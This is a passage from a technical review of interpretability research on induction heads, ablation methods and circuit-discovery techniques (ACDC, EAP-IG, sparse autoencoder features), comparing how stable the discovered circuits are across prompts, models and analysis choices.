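Sabry and Belz suggest that the extra practice created several heads that could replace each other, so removing the strongest ones would have less effect. The evidence for this is limited. In the smallest model, removing random heads raised accuracy by 17%, so small differences in the table may be noise. The study does show that a prefix-matching score poorly predicts how much a model depends on a head, even though it reliably identifies induction heads.

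### When the task is to copy

Induction heads have a clearer role when the right answer is a literal repetition. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave four families of models a list of 500 common words in random order, followed by one word from the middle of the list. They averaged the results over 5,000 orderings to keep words that often go together from affecting the outcome.

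Several models gave the highest probability to the word that had followed the repeated word in the list. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, this probability was about 4%. Removing 100 induction heads lowered it to 1.4%, while removing 100 random heads raised it to 6.9%. Llama showed almost no preference for that word, even though it has induction heads. One repeated word may be too little evidence that the whole list is about to repeat.

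A second experiment made the task explicit. The prompt contained lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and the model had to copy the last list. After recalling a letter, the intact instruction-tuned Llama gave the correct next one 98% of the time. This fell to 28% without the top 50 induction heads and to 90% without 50 random heads. The results were noisy, however. Removing 100 random heads was almost as harmful in Llama as removing 100 induction heads (accuracy fell to 21% and 12%, respectively), and it was more harmful in the instruction-tuned Qwen.

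Bajaj and colleagues compared zero and mean ablation in the experiment with 500 words, replacing attention scores rather than head outputs. Their zero ablation set all of a head's scores to −∞, which shuts off its attention. Their mean ablation gave every score the same value, so the head attended equally to all the words. Both reduced the preference for the next word, but mean ablation reduced it less, so the replacement again changed the size of the effect but not its direction.

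Their random heads all ranked below the top 300 by induction score and were not matched by layer to the removed heads. This control is therefore weaker than the one Crosbie and Shutova used with mean ablation.

### How few heads can break a task

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, rebuilt five of the Foo and Bar tasks and tested Llama-3.1-8B. They measured accuracy separately for inputs that followed the pattern and inputs that did not. A model that always answers "Bar" gets half right overall, but the separate scores show it never recognises the pattern.

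Setting the attention weights to zero in one induction head made little difference. Switching off three or more of the top heads lowered accuracy on inputs that followed the pattern by about 75 points in the letter tasks and by 53 to 63 points in the word tasks. Accuracy on the other inputs showed no clear trend and sometimes improved.

Some of this damage may not be specific to recognising patterns. Doan and colleagues counted whatever token the model wrote next as its answer, and found broken outputs after the ablations. Crosbie and Shutova only compared the probabilities of the allowed labels, so a model that had started producing nonsense could still be scored as correct if the right label was the most probable of them. Doan and colleagues' stricter scoring can make the same ablation look much worse. They also did not exclude function vector heads, so the three heads may have had more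 than one function.

### Models that reuse their layers

The balance between the two kinds of heads also depends on how a model was built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three models based on the same 3-billion-parameter design. The first was an ordinary 36-layer model. The second grew from four layers to 36 during training through repeated duplication of some layers. The third had 28 layers and ran eight of them twice, so each input also passed through 36 layers.

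Duplicating layers also duplicated induction heads. Of the 12 strongest induction heads in the grown model, 10 descended from two heads in the original four layers. The copies could change independently after each duplication, but many remained induction heads.

Kapl and colleagues repeated Yin and Steinhardt's mean ablation with exclusion. Function vector heads mattered more for few-shot performance in all three models, and induction heads mattered more for the token-loss difference. This supports the earlier result well because the models were new. But removing larger shares of the induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. The finding that induction heads barely matter for few-shot accuracy in large models may therefore not apply to every way of building them.

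They also measured the loss at each position in the text after removing 9% of the heads, which shows effects that the token-loss difference misses. Removing function vector heads raised the loss early in the text, and the increase then stayed roughly level. Removing induction heads raised the loss more as the text went on. In the grown and looped models, removing induction heads eventually did more damage than removing function vector heads. In the ordinary model, removing function vector heads remained more harmful even for later tokens.

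This last result seems to conflict with the token-loss difference, which ranked induction heads higher in all three models. An invented example shows how both can be right:

| Heads removed | Rise in loss at token 50 | Rise in loss at token 500 | Fall in token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Induction heads | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Removing function vector heads raises the loss more at both positions, but the increases cancel out when one loss is subtracted from the other. The token-loss difference measures how much a head's importance grows with the length of the text, rather than how much the head helps the model predict.

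Kapl and colleagues also ablated heads differently for the two metrics, which complicates the comparison. For few-shot performance, they replaced a head's output only at the last position of the prompt and at each position the model generated after it. For the loss, they replaced it at every position and used averages from ordinary text. In the few-shot test, an induction head could therefore still work normally while the model read the examples, and later layers could use the results. Crosbie and Shutova replaced outputs throughout the prompt, which may partly explain why they found a larger role for induction heads.

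## 2026: stable components, unstable edges and features

Researchers usually identify induction heads by where the heads attend. An automatic search such as ACDC has no such definition to follow, so its result could depend on details of the prompts that are irrelevant to the task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt measured how much the result depends on those details.

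### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

The task was literal copying. Each prompt had five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. Induction heads do exactly this, and their behavior shouldn't depend on which words appear. The researchers varied only how common the words were. They sorted lowercase words into four bands by frequency in the models' training text, matched the bands for word length, and drew each prompt's words from a single band. A control condition mixed the four bands in their natural proportions.

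They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They drew three new sets of prompts for each model under each of five conditions, which gave 75 circuits. To remove an edge, they replaced the value passing along it with the value from a prompt that had random words instead of the five repeated words.

The circuits were good by the usual standards. The four larger models copy correctly at least 92.9% of the time, and each of their circuits kept at least 80% of its model's accuracy. Removing a circuit's edges from any of the five models left accuracy at 0.44% or less. The smallest model copies correctly only 30% to 67% of the time even with all its edges intact, so its results are harder to interpret.

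The researchers compared circuits by their overlap:

overlap = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in either circuit)

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Share of a circuit's edges found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 74% |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 51% |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 36% |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 39% |
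| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 27% |

An overlap of 0.385 means two circuits of equal size share about 56% of their edges. Circuits from different bands differed slightly more than circuits from the same band, and the gap was statistically reliable in every model.

Two other results suggested specialisation. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had somewhat more edges. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92.1% right on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands got only 71.7% right on the rarer ones. From these results alone, one could conclude that the model copies rare words by a different mechanism.

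### Different edges, the same copying

To test that conclusion, the researchers started from the strict core, which contains only the edges found in all five conditions. They added edges from one band's circuit and measured how much accuracy rose on each band:

transfer = (average gain on the other bands) / (gain on the band the edges came from)

In the largest model, adding the edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, a transfer of 97%. Across the five models, transfer ranged from 81% to 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 0.03. The added edges seem to include everything outside the core, because the gains equal the whole difference between the core and the complete circuits. The researchers, however, describe them as only the edges found in a single condition.

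The strict core alone kept 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. A looser core, made of edges found in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters.

The two cores can differ so much when edges are interchangeable. Suppose edges p and q can each do the same job, and each search keeps whichever one it doesn't delete first. Five searches might keep p, q, p, p and q. Neither edge is in all five circuits, so the strict core has no edge that does the job. But one of them must be in at least three, so the looser core includes it.

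Repeating the search within a band produced the same pattern. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from a band. Yet when the researchers tested each circuit on the prompts used to find the others, average accuracy in every model stayed within 2% of the circuit's accuracy on its own prompts.

For copying, the important heads and the way they work together were stable even though the list of edges was not. In the largest model, the strict core involved only 31% of the heads, but it included all 25 that attended to the answer as an induction head should. Such heads were over-represented in the core of every model above 70 million parameters, and previous-token heads were over-represented in all five models. The weights also fitted the 2021 account, since the induction heads had stronger key composition with earlier previous-token heads than other heads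 in the same layers did.

A more direct test, which didn't use the circuits, copied the residual stream at the last position of one prompt into another prompt. The four larger models then produced the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

They repeated the main comparison on subject-verb agreement, where the model has to choose "is" or "are" despite a nearby noun of the opposite number. Transfer was 94% to 99%. The circuits for rare words were not consistently larger this time, so this part of the apparent specialisation was specific to copying.

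### A task with two real mechanisms

High transfer is informative only if the tests can detect a difference, so the researchers built a task with two mechanisms and trained ten small transformers on it. The first token of each prompt was one of two cues. Under one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy what followed it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed, memorised table. Two prompts that differed only in the cue could therefore have different right answers.

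Seven of the ten models learned both rules. The researchers then checked whether the rules depended on different components by mean-ablating either all the attention heads or all the MLP blocks in the last three of the four layers. In one model, ablating the heads lowered copying from 100% to 0% and left the memorised answers intact. Ablating the MLP blocks lowered the memorised answers to 20% and left copying at 99%. Six models passed this check, and the researchers searched only those for circuits.

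Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Adding edges from one rule's circuit slightly hurt performance on the other rule, with transfer averaging −6%.

The tests can therefore distinguish a mechanism that relies on attention from one that relies on MLP blocks, but they might miss a subtler difference. ACDC also kept or removed each edge for all token positions at once, so transfer would still look high if two bands used the same edge at different positions.

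### Keeping the components or keeping the edges

Researchers can run a circuit with only the edges their search selected, or with every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that most circuit studies use the second, coarser method. In the largest model, the strict core scored 12% with only its own edges and 97% with all the outgoing edges of its components.

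Circuits pass the lenient test so easily partly because it leaves much more of the model running. In the largest model, circuits contain 2.8% of the edges on average, but those edges involve 44% of the heads.

The researchers also tested the circuits with zero and mean ablation. For the mean, they averaged each activation at each token position over the corrupted prompts. The table shows accuracy in the three models with at least 410 million parameters:

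| What stays intact | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The circuit's selected edges | 88% to 96% | about 14% to 43% | 0.5% or less |
| The strict core's selected edges | 12% to 51% | 0.5% or less | 0.5% or less |
| All outgoing edges of the selected components | 97% to 99% (core only) | Not reported | 35% to 90% |

The circuits in these models leave out more than 90% of the edges. Setting all of those edges to zero removes most of each component's normal input, including any constants it relies on. But missing constants can't be the whole explanation, because mean ablation leaves them in place and the circuits still lost more than half of their accuracy under it, while the core lost nearly all of its accuracy. The averages may also be values that the components never produce on a real prompt, as Redwood's researchers had warned.

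Edges found by resampling failed when zeros replaced the resampled values, even on a copying task, where induction heads should work best. The selected components did better, but their test was more lenient and their scores varied widely.

Under resampling, circuits did 0.016 to 0.029 better on their own band than on the others. The researchers attribute this advantage to the resampling itself, because it vanished under zero ablation and was not statistically significant under mean ablation. Neither result is strong evidence for that explanation in the larger models. Under zero ablation, these models scored almost nothing on any band, so no advantage could have shown. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in the three largest models was bigger, between 0.05 and 0.07, but too noisy to be significant. The circuits clearly transfer well, but it remains open whether they are also very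 slightly specialised.

### Scoring edges with gradients

ACDC is slow because it has to run the model again for every edge it tries, and the largest graphs in the Darmstadt study have 80,581 edges. Extracting the 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours. Attribution methods estimate the effect of each replacement instead:

score = (activation on the corrupted input − activation on the clean input) × gradient

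The gradient is the rate at which the metric changes as the activation changes. One backward pass computes the gradients for every edge or component.

The estimate fails where the metric is flat. Suppose the metric equals the activation up to a value of 1 and then stays at 1. The activation is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, so replacing the clean value with the corrupted one lowers the metric by 1. But the gradient at 3 is 0, so the score is 0 too. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. If the activation is 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4 at five such points, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. The score is then (0 − 3) × 0.4 = −1.2, much closer to the true change of −1.

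When the Darmstadt researchers repeated their search with EAP-IG, they got substantially different edges, with an overlap of only 0.28 to 0.60 with the ACDC circuits. At the same size, the EAP-IG circuits for the four larger models recovered just 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, and they needed 2 to 5 times as many edges to recover half of it. The EAP-IG circuits still showed no consistent advantage on their own band, so the finding about transfer held under both search methods even though the edges changed.

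The smallest working set of edges also depends on the exact weights. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trained a small add-on to each model so that the model reproduced its original outputs through fewer and fewer edges. On the task of continuing repeated tokens, EAP-IG circuits in the unmodified models had on average 18 times as many edges as the circuits left after training, at comparable accuracy.

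On the Mary task, the condensed circuit had 24 heads, and earlier research had assigned roles to 17 of them. A circuit of matched accuracy from the unmodified model needed 61 heads, 36 of them without a documented role. This suggests that much of the published head list can survive when most of the edges are removed, but it doesn't prove that the extra heads were idle in the unmodified model, because the training changes the model.

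### When the search settings change as well

The Darmstadt researchers mainly varied the prompts and searched in nearly the same way each time. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) used GPT-2 small and the Mary task throughout and varied seven analysis choices, including the ablation method, the corrupted prompts, the metric and the threshold for circuit size. Every setting came from published code, and Mahale registered the plan before running the main experiment.

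Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%. Their behaviour also showed little agreement, scoring 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The behaviour was located mainly in early layers in about 48% of the circuits and mainly in late layers in 44%.

Some of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and about a third had only 10. A 10-edge circuit that lies inside a 200-edge one has an overlap of just 5%. Mahale therefore also compared circuits of equal size. Pairs still disagreed 27% of the time about which layers mattered most, compared with 38% for random circuits. Agreement was better than chance, but not reliable enough for two analysts to count on getting the same answer.

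The ablation method and the corrupted prompts, acting together, accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size. The metric had the largest effect on the conclusion drawn from the circuit. Fixing the metric alone reduced the share of pairs that disagreed about the circuit's main layers and size from 73% to 59%. Standardising only the ablation method would have left most of this disagreement.

These results conflict with the title claim of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, but perhaps less than it seems. The Darmstadt circuits came from one method, with a threshold chosen so that they performed well, and circuits are more easily interchangeable when they all work. The tasks also differ. The Mary circuit has backup heads, and its score had already proved very sensitive to the test method. Mahale did not run the grid on a copying task, so there is no equally severe test of induction.

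### Lists that agree for an uninteresting reason

Li and Subramani studied components rather than edges. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every attention head and MLP block with EAP-IG and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the examples. They measured reuse, the average share of an example's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit. Median reuse across models and tasks was 88.6%, but it was 3.9% when they scored individual MLP neurons instead.

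Component lists look very stable by this measure, but they could score that way simply because they consist mostly of MLP blocks. Gemma-2-2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks. The top 10% is 24 components, and on average 20 to 24 of them were MLP blocks, depending on the task. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must have at least 22 in common, so the lists would agree across examples and tasks almost regardless of what the model was doing.

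An MLP block is also a much larger unit than a head. Each block in this model contains 9,216 neurons, and the method ranks it as one component alongside single heads. Li and Subramani suggest that the blocks do general work that every task needs, such as retrieving stored knowledge. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

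This explains why removing another task's circuit damaged a task nearly as much as removing its own. It also complicates the comparison with random components. A random control is supposed to contain the same mix of components as the circuit, but if the circuit contains 24 of the 26 MLP blocks, only two are left for the control. The damage in the Gemma models is therefore hard to separate from the effect of losing nearly all the MLP blocks.

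A second scoring method, relevance patching, changes how the gradient passes backwards through the model. Its circuits overlapped with the EAP-IG circuits for the same task by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Changing the scoring method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

Changing the ablation method altered much less. The table compares zero ablation with mean ablation, for which the researchers averaged over the corrupted inputs:

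| Average across models and tasks, EAP-IG | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extra damage over random components, as a share of original accuracy | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Extra damage over other tasks' component circuits, in points | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Extra damage over other tasks' neuron circuits, in points | 29.4 | 36.1 |

Zero ablation and mean ablation of component circuits caused accuracy drops with a correlation of 0.97, so the damage barely depends on which method is used. Because both tests used the same circuits, however, the correlation doesn't show that a search using mean ablation would find the same components. The disagreement between the two scoring methods is a reason not to assume it would.

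Induction heads are less exposed to this problem, because being large or useful for everything does not help a head meet the definition. The core in the copying experiment also favoured induction heads over the far more numerous heads that mainly attend to the start of the text.

### Smaller units, less agreement

Neuron circuits had the opposite strengths. Removing a task's own neurons hurt that task far more than removing another task's neurons, but few neurons recurred across examples. One reason may be that models represent more features than they have neurons or dimensions, so a single neuron can take part in several unrelated computations.

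Sparse autoencoders are meant to help with this. They are separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers call these patterns features and hope each one has a single meaning. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments on Gemma-2-2B with a dictionary of about 16,000 features for each layer. Average reuse was 17% for features, compared with 9% for neurons and more than 90% for components. The feature circuits were about as specific to their tasks as the neuron circuits.

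On the Mary task, 256 features appeared for at least half of the examples, and removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from sentence to sentence.

### An induction feature that depends on the ablation method

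Features add another step at which the ablation method can change the result, because a claim may now include which head produces which feature. For example, one of about 16,000 features in a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is much more active on 2,000 sequences of the form A B … A than on matched controls. In ordinary text, it responds to the second occurrence of a recently repeated word or phrase, as in "Never stop. Never break."

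Ablating heads in that layer one at a time changes the feature's activity as follows:

| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Under zero ablation, head 3 looks like the main source of the feature. Under mean ablation, removing head 3 makes the feature slightly more active, and no single head looks responsible. But the link between head 6 and another feature in the same dictionary, which responds to parallel phrasing, holds under both methods. Ablating head 6 reduces that feature's activation by about 30% in each case.

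The 57% drop for head 3 may reflect an unnatural state, since a head's output is never exactly zero in training. But mean ablation could also be hiding the head's effect, because the averages came from the same A B … A sequences, which all contain a repeat. If head 3 writes much the same signal whenever a word recurs, its average still contains that signal, and mean ablation would leave the feature active even though the head drives it. Wang and colleagues chose their reference sentences for the Mary task to avoid this problem.

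Replacing head 3's output with its output on text without repeats could separate the two explanations. The available results cover only zero and mean ablation, in one layer of one model.
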